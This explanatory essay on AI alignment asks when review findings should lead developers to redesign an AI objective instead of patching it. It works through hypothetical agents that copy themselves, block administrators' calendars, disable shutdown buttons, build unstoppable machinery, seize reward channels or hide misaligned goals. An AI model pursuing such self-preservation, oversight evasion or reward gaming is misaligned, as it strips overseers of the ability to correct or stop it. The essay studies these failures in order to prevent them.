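# When repeated review findings should trigger redesign of an AI objective rather than further patching

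## Reviewing an AI objective and the two ways to answer a flaw

An AI system's objective is what its developers build or train it to bring about. A design review is a deliberate search for ways in which a proposed objective could lead to harm. Reviewers can do this on paper, before the system exists, or alongside tests of the finished product. When they find a flaw, the developers can either block the harmful behaviour and keep the objective, or replace the objective. Blocking is usually quicker, so developers tend to try it first, and the reviewers often then find another flaw.

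### Objectives written down and objectives learned

Some objectives are formulas. In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible final outcome, higher for better ones. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents such an agent's situation as a tree in which every path ends in an outcome with a utility between 0 and 1. At some forks, chance determines the branch. At the others, the agent takes the branch with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities it could end up with, weighted by their probabilities. Because nothing else affects the choice, if the people who wrote the function left out something they care about, the agent will trade it away for the smallest gain in what they put in.

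Reviewers can at least work out the consequences of a formula by argument alone. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical design for a general intelligence that no real computer could run, maximises the number that arrives on a reward channel. Hutter imagined that the programmers would control the channel and use it to train the agent to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would score higher by taking control of the channel from them. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, recounts the episode and adds that this behaviour would not be a malfunction, because the specification ranks it highest.

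Trained models give reviewers much less to examine. Developers choose rewards and examples, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its behaviour scores well. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, someone has to write the reward function that scores the behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the subject, cites the "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of such a score. This is a claim about what goals are, and it doesn't imply that a model comes to pursue the reward its developers used.

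Training gives a model dispositions that can differ from what its developers intended, either because the reward was wrong or because the model learned the wrong thing from a correct reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls it goal misspecification when a training objective fails to capture what people want. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes a system that was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top. It learned to turn the red brick on end and let go.

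Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is exactly right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a game in which the agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. During training, reaching the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that such a system remains competent in new situations but applies its skills to a goal that nobody chose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from its experiments that optimising a model for an objective does not guarantee that the model will pursue that objective rather than a proxy for it.

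Reviewers cannot settle what objective a model has learned by inspecting its internals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the term "internally-represented goals" for both explicit learned reward models and implicit representations that play the same role. These goals are hard to find. Thorstad, who is sceptical about catastrophic risk from power-seeking AI, grants that current systems remain difficult to interpret and that a system with bad goals might have reason to hide them. Reviewers must therefore infer a trained model's objective from its reward and its behaviour.

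### Why reviewers look for power and self-preservation

Reviewers pay special attention to acquiring power and avoiding shutdown because an objective can produce both behaviours without any mention of either. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. The machine has a reason to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off, and a reason to acquire resources, because more resources would mean better chess. His earlier paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He allows for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off.

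*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalized this as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Giving an agent a small goal doesn't guarantee that it won't pursue such aims. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips could finish the job and then go on gathering resources to keep rechecking the count, as long as gathering them has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do.

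Tarsney's argument starts from the set of "lotteries" open to an agent, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has others. Its best option therefore can't be worse than destruction, whatever it values, and for some utility functions it is strictly better. An agent whose utility function is picked at random, with no bias towards any outcome, is more likely to choose survival than not.

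The result is stronger when a position expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money, energy or computing power approximately do. Then any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose that position with probability 1, and will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. But Tarsney acknowledges that these conditions are demanding. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and many pairs of positions can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. He expects the thesis to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

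*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) makes a different argument for trained models. The values a goal assigns to situations that never came up in training had no effect on the rewards the model received, so rearranging those values gives a different goal that fits the training record equally well. Suppose the model is in a new situation where it can shut down or keep running, and its goal ranks shutting down highest. Swapping the value of the shutdown state with that of another state the model could reach and stay in gives a goal that fits the training data equally well but favours staying on. Because there is one shutdown state and there may be many others to swap it with, goals that favour staying on may outnumber those that favour shutting down. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, but it explains why a clean training record is weak evidence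 about how a model will respond to shutdown if training never included one.

Critics accept only a weaker version of this thesis. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also works with randomly selected desires but finds milder tendencies, such as biases towards leaving less to chance and keeping one's present desires. Thorstad says the thesis conflates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals with the claim that the agent will pursue power. He says money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He thinks language models have enough moral understanding to behave similarly. When he gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave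 the right reasons.

A chat answer about a hypothetical is weak evidence of what an agent does in the middle of a long task with real tools. But the bank robbery point is a good one, and it limits what reviewers may conclude. They can use the fact that power is useful for most goals to decide where to look. Before they can report a finding, they still need to show that seizing power is the best move under this objective in some situation the system could meet, or that the trained model actually seizes power.

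### One round of review

Suppose a company plans to run an agent that arranges meetings for its staff and earns one point for each completed booking. It completes 40 a day, 20 before noon and 20 after. On some days an administrator switches it off from noon until the next morning. The agent has access to the company's servers and could set up a copy of itself in the time it takes to complete one booking. The copy would keep collecting points after the original was switched off.

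The reviewers attack the objective by asking which course of action scores best. Let *p* be the probability of a stop at noon. Without a copy, the agent's expected score is 40 − 20*p* points. With a copy, it gets 39 for certain. Copying scores higher whenever *p* is greater than 1/20, so an administrator who switches the agent off even one day in ten gives it a reason to become hard to switch off, although the reward contains nothing about survival. The reviewers now have a finding, meaning one demonstrated way that a system or its objective leads to an unwanted result.

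Suppose they also notice that the agent could fill the administrator's calendar with noon meetings so that nobody is free to stop it. This is a different action with the same cause, which is that the agent makes fewer bookings if it is stopped. Findings that share an underlying cause form a failure class. Putting meetings in the wrong time zone would also be a finding, but it would belong to a different class and probably come from a line of faulty code.

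A patch is a change that blocks a particular finding or class of failure but leaves the objective unchanged. Here the company could stop the agent from copying itself by forbidding it and removing the agent's permission to start programs on other servers. But the agent would still lose 20 points if it were stopped at noon, so it would have the same incentive as before to use the calendar trick. A broader patch could forbid every action that makes the agent harder to switch off, if someone can specify exactly which actions those are.

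A redesign replaces the objective or the training process that produces it. Instead of counting bookings, the company could score the agent on the share of requests it turns into completed bookings, counting only requests that arrive while it is running. If it succeeds with 95 in 100, its expected score at the start of the day is 95 per cent whether or not the administrator is going to stop it at noon. Time spent on a copy would leave a request unanswered and lower the score. The agent would therefore gain nothing by making a copy or blocking the administrator's calendar, and the company would need no rule against either.

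The new objective also has to be reviewed, and the review would find a flaw. If the agent completes all 20 of its morning requests, stopping at noon fixes the day's score at 100 per cent, while taking another 20 would lower the expected score to 97.5. The agent therefore does best by getting someone to switch it off early. That is less alarming than an agent that copies itself across the servers, but the staff would still lose their afternoon bookings.

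If the scheduling agent is a trained model, it contains no formula for the company to edit, so redesign means changing the rewards or the examples and training again. As the coin game illustrates, a better reward doesn't ensure that the model has learned to pursue it, so the company would then have to test whether the new model still avoids a stop.

### Attack, repair and renewed attack

A red team is a group of people who attack a system on its owner's behalf, a term AI developers borrowed from cybersecurity. A red-team cycle is a series of repeated rounds of attack and repair on the same system. The term covers a wide range of practices. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed cases and research literature and found significant questions about exactly what AI red-teaming means and how it relates to red-teaming in cybersecurity.

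The timing of a review affects whether a flaw leads to a patch or a redesign. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming practice, reports that development is typically complete before the red team begins, so people treat its work as "the last pass" and any finding may mean costly rework. This timing also implicitly limits what the team can challenge. A patch is then the natural response, and people may never discuss the objective. When a review is done on paper, like Hay's of AIXI, replacing the objective takes little more work than rewriting it, though the review can't catch what a model will learn in training.

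Both kinds of review call for the security mindset, an attitude from computer security. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) contrasts this attitude, which involves thinking about how to make things fail, with good engineering, which involves thinking about how to make them work. When Schneier learned of a liquid that marks valuables as their owner's, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police. A reviewer with this mindset habitually asks how an AI objective's design can fail and presumes it flawed until it survives sustained attack.

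Some of Schneier's readers objected that good engineers study failure all the time. Another reader replied that engineers mostly study failures that nobody intended, such as those caused by floods or lightning, whereas security people deal with someone deliberately gaming the system. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring action is closer to the security case, even if it isn't hostile, because its search can expose gaps in the objective that a natural event would not.

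Reviewers with this habit will keep finding things. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) conclude from their experience at Microsoft that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. If they are right, even a system with a sound objective will keep producing findings, so developers can't treat each new one as a reason to start again. But some people in computer security think that enough flaws discredit a whole design. How many findings, and of what kind, should lead developers to stop patching and redesign the objective?

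## The argument that a stream of flaws discredits the objective

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks a single finding can be enough to discredit an objective, even if only an absurdly unlikely situation would produce it. In the Arbital entry on the AI safety mindset, which he edited with others, he argues that a strange special case matters because it shows that the algorithm is wrong. If he is right, developers who only block the special case miss most of what they could learn from it.

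### Why an unlikely failure matters

Yudkowsky sets out the reasoning in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional conversation between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional. Amber doesn't see why security needs to be its own subject, since programmers already try to stop their programs from misbehaving. Coral asks her to imagine a program that takes one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, and that does something its designer never intended on 10¹⁰⁰ of them. A random input has about a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of being one of those. Even at a billion inputs a second, nobody would hit one by accident before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might find one.

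Amber takes this to mean that programmers are trying to outwit a clever opponent. Coral answers that the opponent matters less than the optimisation. Any process that systematically selects for some outcome, hostile or not, can drive a program into states its designer didn't imagine. This lets Yudkowsky apply the lesson to AI, because an agent searching for a high score can reach states it would almost never meet by chance.

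The conversation then turns to a file of passwords. Someone with what Coral calls "ordinary paranoia" imagines an intruder reading the file, so they encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. Coral asks why they shouldn't hide seven keys in seven places. Amber can tell this would be silly, and Coral explains that an intruder who has the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can collect the other keys the same way. All seven hiding places depend on the assumption that nobody can read the disk.

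The standard solution doesn't need that assumption. The computer stores a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that can't practically be reversed, and checks a login by hashing what the user typed. An intruder can then read the whole file without obtaining a password that works. Hashing is loosely like a redesign, whereas adding a hiding place is like a patch. The analogy is loose because hashing doesn't change the login system's purpose, while Yudkowsky wants to replace the AI's purpose itself.

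Coral takes the same attitude to crashes. When an input crashes the system, an ordinary paranoid asks whether anyone could use the crash to steal data and, if not, moves on to something more urgent. Coral concludes that her beliefs about the code were false, so she no longer knows what else it might do. Amber suggests that weird failures warn of more realistic problems to come, like canaries in a coal mine. Coral doesn't quite agree, because the odd case already refutes something she was relying on, whether or not a more realistic problem follows.

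In both texts, Yudkowsky quotes a real example from the computer scientist Ed Felten. Companies sent out emails with a made-up "do not reply" address at a domain they didn't own, presumably assuming that any replies would be harmless. Someone registered the domain and began receiving the companies' bounced messages, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A careful person could have foreseen that some of this traffic was dangerous, but a company that refused to put an address it didn't control on its emails would have been safe without having to foresee the danger.

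For AI, Yudkowsky draws a harsher conclusion. Suppose an artificial general intelligence, meaning one as versatile as a person, would hurt people if it suddenly gained enormous power. Then, he says, its designers have built something that is in some sense trying to hurt them and failing only because it isn't capable enough. They shouldn't rely on clever defences to make sure that it never finds a way. They should build a different system. (Arbital turns this into a test that asks what an AI would do if it were omniscient and omnipotent.)

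### Checking the engineering examples

Arbital's entry offers two precedents. The first is OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. According to Arbital, they treat any bug that causes a crash as a security flaw, however exotic the trigger, because a crash shows that the code doesn't stay within its proper bounds. The second is NASA, which faces no intelligent adversary but often gets only one attempt. If its engineers learned that a space probe's operating system would crash when seven planets lined up perfectly, they wouldn't dismiss the bug on the grounds that the planets will never line up during the mission. They control the code, so they have no reason to tolerate a known crash.

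Yudkowsky thinks this standard suits space probes, the software that operates a nuclear reactor's control rods and especially advanced AI, because their flaws have to be fixed before they cause a failure. He doesn't recommend it for a word processor, whose makers can wait for a customer to complain. He also admits that systems built to this standard still fail sometimes.

The planets are hypothetical, and the entry cites no NASA rule, project or decision behind the example. The example explains the standard well enough, but it isn't evidence that NASA follows it.

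OpenBSD's developers describe methods that match much of what Yudkowsky says. OpenBSD says a team of six to twelve people has been auditing the system file by file since the summer of 1996, looking for basic software bugs more than for security holes. *Code Audited for Errors*, an OpenBSD presentation slide, advises against spending time on whether a bug is exploitable, because it is more useful to fix it and move on. Project leader Theo de Raadt defended this approach after a bug the team had already fixed turned out to be exploitable. According to the mailing list Information Security News, he said it wasn't the team's role to check each bug for exploitability, and that they couldn't issue a patch for 800 bugs that might or might not be dangerous.

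The claim about crashes is less accurate. In February 2007 Core Security showed OpenBSD's developers that specially made network packets could crash the kernel, the core of the operating system. Core Security's *OpenBSD's IPv6 mbufs Remote Kernel Buffer Overflow* (2007) gives a day-by-day account. The developers wrote a fix within a week, but replied that they no longer used the word "vulnerability" for bugs that only let a remote attacker crash a machine. They added that it would be surprising if anyone could run their own code through a bug so deep in that part of the system. On 5 March Core Security wrote a program that did so. OpenBSD published its repair as a "reliability fix" on 7 March and relabelled it a "security fix" two days later. *OpenBSD IPv6 kernel buffer overflow vulnerability* (2007), a notice from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, confirms that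 attackers could use the bug to crash a machine or run code on it.

OpenBSD kept the distinction afterwards. *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs*, a review of two years of the project's later corrections, reports that OpenBSD still labels each one as a security, reliability or interoperability fix. So Yudkowsky overstated the policy, but the 2007 episode supports his reason for wanting it. The developers judged from their understanding of the code that a crash was the worst that could happen, and Core Security proved them wrong in less than a week.

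OpenBSD is a much weaker precedent for abandoning a design. Its auditors found thousands of errors, by the slide's count, and repaired them without starting the system over. One developer explained in the same mailing-list report that when they identify a new kind of error, they search the entire source code for similar bugs. Even the hostile *Development practises*, on isopenbsdsecu.re, which criticises the audits for missing simple bugs, calls for defences that eliminate whole classes of bug. Both approaches go further than patching one flaw at a time, but they fall well short of concluding that the flaws discredit the whole system.

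### How much a count of findings proves

Probabilities make the argument easier to assess. In this example, a design is sound if its objective is right and unsound if its objective is wrong. Suppose a round of review turns up 1 finding on average when the design is sound and 4 when it is unsound, and that the number of findings follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. The probability of exactly *k* findings in a round that averages *m* is then *m*ᵏe⁻ᵐ/*k*!, where e is about 2.718. Before the review, the developers put the odds that their design is sound at 4 to 1, which means a 20 per cent probability that it is unsound. The reviewers then report 3, 4 and 3 findings in three rounds.

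The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable this record is if the design is unsound than if it is sound. The factorials cancel, leaving (4¹⁰e⁻¹²) / (1¹⁰e⁻³) = 4¹⁰e⁻⁹, or about 129. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 129 gives odds of about 32 to 1 that the design is unsound, a probability of 97 per cent.

Each finding multiplies the odds that the design is unsound by 4. Each round also divides those odds by about 20, however many findings it produces, because an unsound design should produce more findings per round than a sound one. A round with three findings therefore counts against the design, and a round with two counts slightly in its favour.

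Now suppose the reviewers are skilled enough to average 3 findings a round even on sound designs, while the average for unsound designs is still 4. The likelihood ratio for the same ten findings becomes (4/3)¹⁰ × e⁻³, or about 0.88, and the probability that the design is unsound ends at 18 per cent, slightly below its starting value.

| Stage | Total findings | Probability unsound, if sound designs average 1 a round | Probability unsound, if sound designs average 3 a round |
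|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| After round 1 | 3 | 44% | 18% |
| After round 2 | 7 | 91% | 20% |
| After round 3 | 10 | 97% | 18% |

The reviewers did the same work and wrote the same reports in both columns. A count of findings means little unless the developers know how many the same reviewers would find in a sound design, and they often won't know that. If they think averages of 1 and 3 are equally likely for sound designs, the probability is about 31 per cent. This is much closer to 18 per cent than to 97 because ten findings are strong evidence that these reviewers find a lot even in sound designs.

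Reviewers who start out pessimistic still need a base rate. Arbital recommends presuming that the next AI safety proposal is flawed, partly because most earlier ones were not complete solutions. Someone who accepts this might start with an 80 per cent probability that the design is unsound. If the reviewers find 3 flaws a round in sound designs, the ten findings lower that probability to 78 per cent. That person may be right to demand a redesign, but the findings don't strengthen the case for one.

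Good base rates for how many flaws reviewers find in a sound system are hard to come by. The closest evidence in security comes from systems that experts have examined for years, such as OpenBSD. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter studied fifteen versions of it over 7.5 years and found that 62 per cent of the reported vulnerabilities had been there since the first of those versions. A system can therefore keep yielding old flaws for years under continuous audit, and Microsoft's red team expects the same of AI products. Base rates are even harder to find for new kinds of AI. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), the sequel to the dialogue, Coral calls it "serious business" when a system is so novel that its builders must invent their own best practices. Such a system also has few sound predecessors that could supply a base rate. Developers could at least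 have their reviewers attack older systems that have held up well in use, and treat the result as a rough baseline.

The calculation also assumes that findings are independent. In the scheduling example, the agent's copy of itself and its calendar trick had the same cause, so counting both counts the same evidence twice. If the averages of 1 and 4 referred to separate causes, and the ten findings had only four causes between them, the likelihood ratio would drop from 129 to about 0.03, and the probability that the design is unsound would drop to less than 1 per cent.

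In Yudkowsky's own argument, a single finding is enough to show that a design is unsound if a sound design would never produce that kind of finding. Coral reasons this way about crashes, and Hay's criticism of AIXI works the same way. This reasoning is harder to apply to a trained model. A model that has learned the intended goal can still blunder in a situation unlike anything in its training, so a sound objective rarely makes a particular bad action impossible.

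### Whether alignment resembles computer security

Alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, may be too different from computer security for these lessons to transfer. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised this in the discussion below the Arbital entry. He thought it reasonable to assume, as a precaution, that a system built to maximise something might do it extremely well, but considerably more speculative to assume that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers in training, may produce a malicious superintelligence whenever people use it to do something impressive.

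Christiano separated two problems. In the first, developers optimise a system for X and are unhappy when they get X, as when AIXI seizes its reward channel. In the second, they optimise a system for X but it ends up pursuing a different goal, Y, as in the coin game. Christiano expected most serious people to accept that the second problem can occur, but he said Yudkowsky had asserted, not shown, that it resembles working against an intelligent adversary.

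Yudkowsky replied that both problems call for a cryptographer's habits. With X, designers have to foresee the best-scoring outcome, so their search of the options competes with the AI's. He thinks Y fails to match X by default. Natural selection optimised humans for passing on their genes, but people need technical training to understand that criterion and feel no particular sympathy for it once they do. Training a system to play Go also produces one that optimises a target merely related to Go, although with work developers can bring the target close enough to winning that the system wins. A sufficiently advanced system that pursues Y might also pass itself off as one that pursues X. Developers who have fixed every divergence they noticed therefore still don't know what remains. They need to write down why they think the remaining divergence is small and let others attack the reasoning.

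This is a good defence of outside scrutiny, but it makes counting findings less reliable. If an unsound model can pass as sound, it may yield fewer findings than an honest but clumsy one, so a low count would not be reassuring. Christiano's distinction also affects what developers should replace. They need a new reward when a finding shows that they asked for the wrong X. But if the model learned Y from a correct reward, rewriting the reward may achieve nothing, and they have to change the examples or some other part of training.

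Christiano also objected that researchers can't work on everything. Some approaches to controlling AI have failings that would make them impractical, such as making systems 100 times as expensive to run, while others only look troubling to someone with a security mindset. He preferred to find workable approaches first and become more conservative later, and he guessed that this order would also have been right in the early days of cryptography. This is a reason to delay the strict standard during early research, but a weaker one once a company has a working system and is deciding whether to release it.

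Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, rejects the analogy more thoroughly. A security measure that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But if a training method produces an AI with good values 99 per cent of the time, gradient descent won't change its tendencies to defeat the method. Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution, since developers could train several models and have them check one another. He grants that users attack chatbots with prompts designed to make them misbehave, but points out that the chatbot isn't attacking itself. Even a very moral person would do wrong under enough pain or exhaustion, and nobody concludes from this that all humans have bad values. Pope's criterion is whether a system steers towards or away from the inputs that break its values.

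Pope also rejects the comparison with natural selection. Evolution shaped the human learning process and its built-in rewards, and each person then acquired values over a lifetime. Gradient descent instead acts directly on what the model learns, using data and rewards that developers choose. Pope therefore thinks that analogies to evolution provide roughly no evidence about how hard alignment is, and that researchers would do much better to study how individual people acquire their values. People like ice cream even though it didn't exist when their taste for sugar and fat evolved, and Pope takes this as a lesson that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions. He adds that this isn't easy, because developers often don't know the exact shape of the rewards they use.

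A commenter on Pope's essay replied that malicious users are not the only minds involved, because the AI is itself intelligent. The commenter argued that computer security differs from other software work because the system is "thinking back", and that an alignment technique that works only because the model isn't thinking about it may stop working when the model is. Pope answered that the laws governing training don't think back. He agreed that a misaligned AI would, and that people facing one should adopt a security mindset, but he thought the task was to avoid creating one. The commenter accepted that training is neutral but described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well. Developers have to choose the score and the data before the search begins, and the commenter thought that most choices would lead to a system with the wrong goals.

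The two of them agree on more than the exchange suggests, and Coral's remark about optimisation explains why. Training can exploit a flaw in a reward without any adversary being involved, as it did when the robot turned over the red brick instead of stacking it. When a system is being optimised hard for a high score, rare flaws in that score are the ones to worry about, so Pope's 99 per cent is not very reassuring. Users who hunt for strange prompts are real adversaries, but they are attacking the model's robustness, and a hundred successful prompts may be very little evidence about whether the model has the wrong goal. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, an essay on the same dispute, argues that a system's builders need to spend a lot of extra effort on security if much more powerful optimisers surround it.

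Pope's last objection is that it is harder to tell whether an alignment proposal has been broken than whether a computer security attack worked. People can usually check the attack, he says, but when someone publishes an alignment result, everyone disagrees about what it means. One poster constructed a case in which gradient descent produced a self-reinforcing pattern that hijacked the search, as some theorists had feared. The case had 16 dimensions and looked nothing like normal practice. More than two years later, someone else tried 1,000 dimensions, still a far smaller scale than any realistic model, and got very different results, which people also disagreed about.

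Arbital's partial answer is to state proposals formally where possible. That worked for AIXI, but a trained model contains no formula for its goal. Its developers and critics can therefore accept the same finding and still disagree about whether the goal is at fault. They can't resolve that disagreement until they agree on what a model with the right goal would have done in the same test.

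## Why a restriction on an unchanged objective invites the next failure

When an objective is a formula, reviewers can judge a patch without counting findings. They can work out which plan the agent will choose once the patch rules out its first choice, and that plan is often very similar to the first. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this pattern, in which the agent replaces a forbidden action with the closest permitted one that serves the same objective.

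### How one patch leads to the next

Suppose that in one round of a review, the plan that scores best under an AI's utility function is one the developers don't want. They add a penalty that covers this plan. The best plan under the patched function is harmless, so the patch seems to have worked. Later the AI gets more computing power or a better understanding of the world, and can consider plans it couldn't before. One of these closely resembles the unwanted plan but falls just outside the penalty. It scores best under the patched function, so the developers need another penalty.

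Arbital's example is an AI that maximises human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Suppose these plans score 40. The AI later learns enough to consider giving people heroin, which scores 90. The developers add a penalty of 100 for heroin, which lowers its score to −10, and the AI goes back to telling jokes. Then it considers giving people cocaine, which scores 88 and carries no penalty.

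In the story, the developers penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and later any drug that the AI administers by force. The AI considers building a separate machine to administer heroin, then paying people to administer it, then running an advertising campaign so that people take it voluntarily. The developers penalise all of these, and the AI returns to the landladies. All seems well until the AI becomes so capable that no one can edit it against its will, and it notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

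Each penalty blocked the plan that prompted it, but the AI was still maximising a state of the brain, which is why heroin had scored well. A clean retest straight after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the problem is fixed, because a substitute plan may appear only when the AI has more options.

The story is invented, but something similar happened to the organisers of a naval wargame tournament in the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko found that damaged warships could trade places with fuel tenders behind the line, a manoeuvre that the rules allowed but players had used only in desperation. The organisers slowed the swap for 1982. By Lenat's account, the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. One of them favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it wouldn't make the fleet less agile.

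Arbital gives three preconditions for the pattern. The AI must choose plans by their consequences, or run some other search that keeps applying the criterion that favoured the first bad plan. The domain must be rich, meaning it contains too many neighbouring plans for anyone to be sure they have described them all. And the AI must lack a complete specification of what its developers value in that domain.

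Patching can end when there are few enough options to check or when the goal can be defined exactly. If a tic-tac-toe program's utility function penalises playing in the centre, its designers can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is nearly equivalent to the centre. Chess is much too large to check this way, but a chess program can have an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching its criteria for good play. Arbital contrasts this with an early, weak program that, for some reason, keeps throwing its queen to the right-hand edge of the board. If its programmers forbid that move, it may well throw the queen to the left-hand edge.

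The scheduling agent that earned a point per booking meets all three conditions, which is why it could still use the calendar trick after it was banned from copying itself. Arbital argues that a category broad enough to cover everything the agent's developers don't want would be simple only to people. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it covers has a very complicated boundary that a few labelled examples won't convey. The entry suggests restricting an AI to a list of approved kinds of plan instead of allowing everything except a list of banned ones. That makes the domain less rich, though it probably also makes the AI less useful.

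### The shutdown problem as a record of review

Researchers have attacked and repaired a long series of theoretical proposals for meeting a requirement that seems modest, that an agent let people switch it off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They chose the shutdown button as a small, formal case of correction and didn't expect to fit such buttons to real agents.

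"Corrigibility" first considers adding penalties for deceiving the programmers, blocking access to the shutdown button and building new agents without one. It rejects the idea because an agent with a motive to mislead its programmers will look for ways of influencing them that the written definition of deception doesn't cover, a reason Arbital also gives. The paper compares such penalties to fixing a toaster design that would burn the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

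Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry that argues for designs in which the AI and its operators never come into conflict, describes how an agent's motive to get around shutdown takes a new form with each special clause designers add. If a clause makes the agent value having a shutdown button, the agent still has a reason to stop people pressing it. If another makes it value the button being pressed whenever people want that, it has a reason to change what they want. If a third makes it value shutting down after a press, it has a reason to build a second agent to finish its task.

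In the model Soares and colleagues use, the agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. The function U_N is the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want, and they don't fully trust it. U_S rewards shutting down. A combined function applies U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. It should make the agent shut down after a press, give it no reason to prevent or cause a press, and make it build only successors that also obey the button. Otherwise the agent should maximise U_N.

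Suppose the agent expects a payoff of 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down. There is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and disabling the button reduces the payoff by 1. Leaving the button alone has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Disabling it has an expected payoff of 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it.

The obvious repair is to add 8 to the shutdown branch, which makes both branches worth 10. The agent then leaves the button alone, because disabling it is still worth only 9. But the programmers have to get the number right. If they add 12, a press is worth 14 and leaving the button alone is worth 12, so the agent would give up 1 to guarantee a press. Soares and colleagues point out that this could be very dangerous. An agent that can't reach its own button might do something harmful to make the programmers press it.

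A fixed number also goes out of date. If the agent wins a lottery and now expects 20 from carrying on, leaving the button alone is worth 15 and disabling it is worth 19. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which keeps the two branches equal. In the paper's version, the programmers add an offset *f* to the shutdown branch, which depends on the agent's first action *a*:

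*f*(*a*) = E[U_N | no press; *a*] − E[U_S | press; *a*]

E is the expected value. The offset is 10 − 2 = 8 at the start and 20 − 2 = 18 after the lottery win. The agent will no longer give up anything to make a press more or less likely.

The agent also won't give up any utility to keep the button working. Suppose the button breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.1. The agent expects 9.9 if it repairs the button, whether or not anyone later presses it, and 10 if it doesn't, so it leaves the button broken. The paper proves that until somebody presses the button, the agent acts exactly like a U_N maximiser that is certain nobody will.

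The same flaw affects anything the agent builds. One example in the paper is an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose programming the machines to stop when someone presses the button reduces utility by 0.1, and U_S falls by 1,000 if they don't stop.

| | Machines ignore the button | Machines obey the button |
|---|---|---|
| Expected U_N if nobody presses | 10 | 9.9 |
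| Expected U_S if somebody presses | −998 | 2 |
| Offset | 1,008 | 7.9 |
| Total if somebody presses | 10 | 9.9 |

The offset fully compensates the agent for the loss of 1,000, so the agent saves the 0.1 and builds machines that can't be stopped. Increasing the loss doesn't change this, because the offset grows with it.

The paper also finds that the agent has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose U_N gives it 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. It acts as if the arm could stop the coin from landing tails. An agent that can't press its own button might commit to doing damage whenever it has bad luck, so that the programmers press the button.

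Later attempts had similar problems. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes an agent that treats the chance of a button press as fixed at, say, 25 per cent, so that it has no reason to try to change it. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. Because it treats a press as 25 per cent likely, it behaves as if it had cut the chance of impact to 25 per cent.

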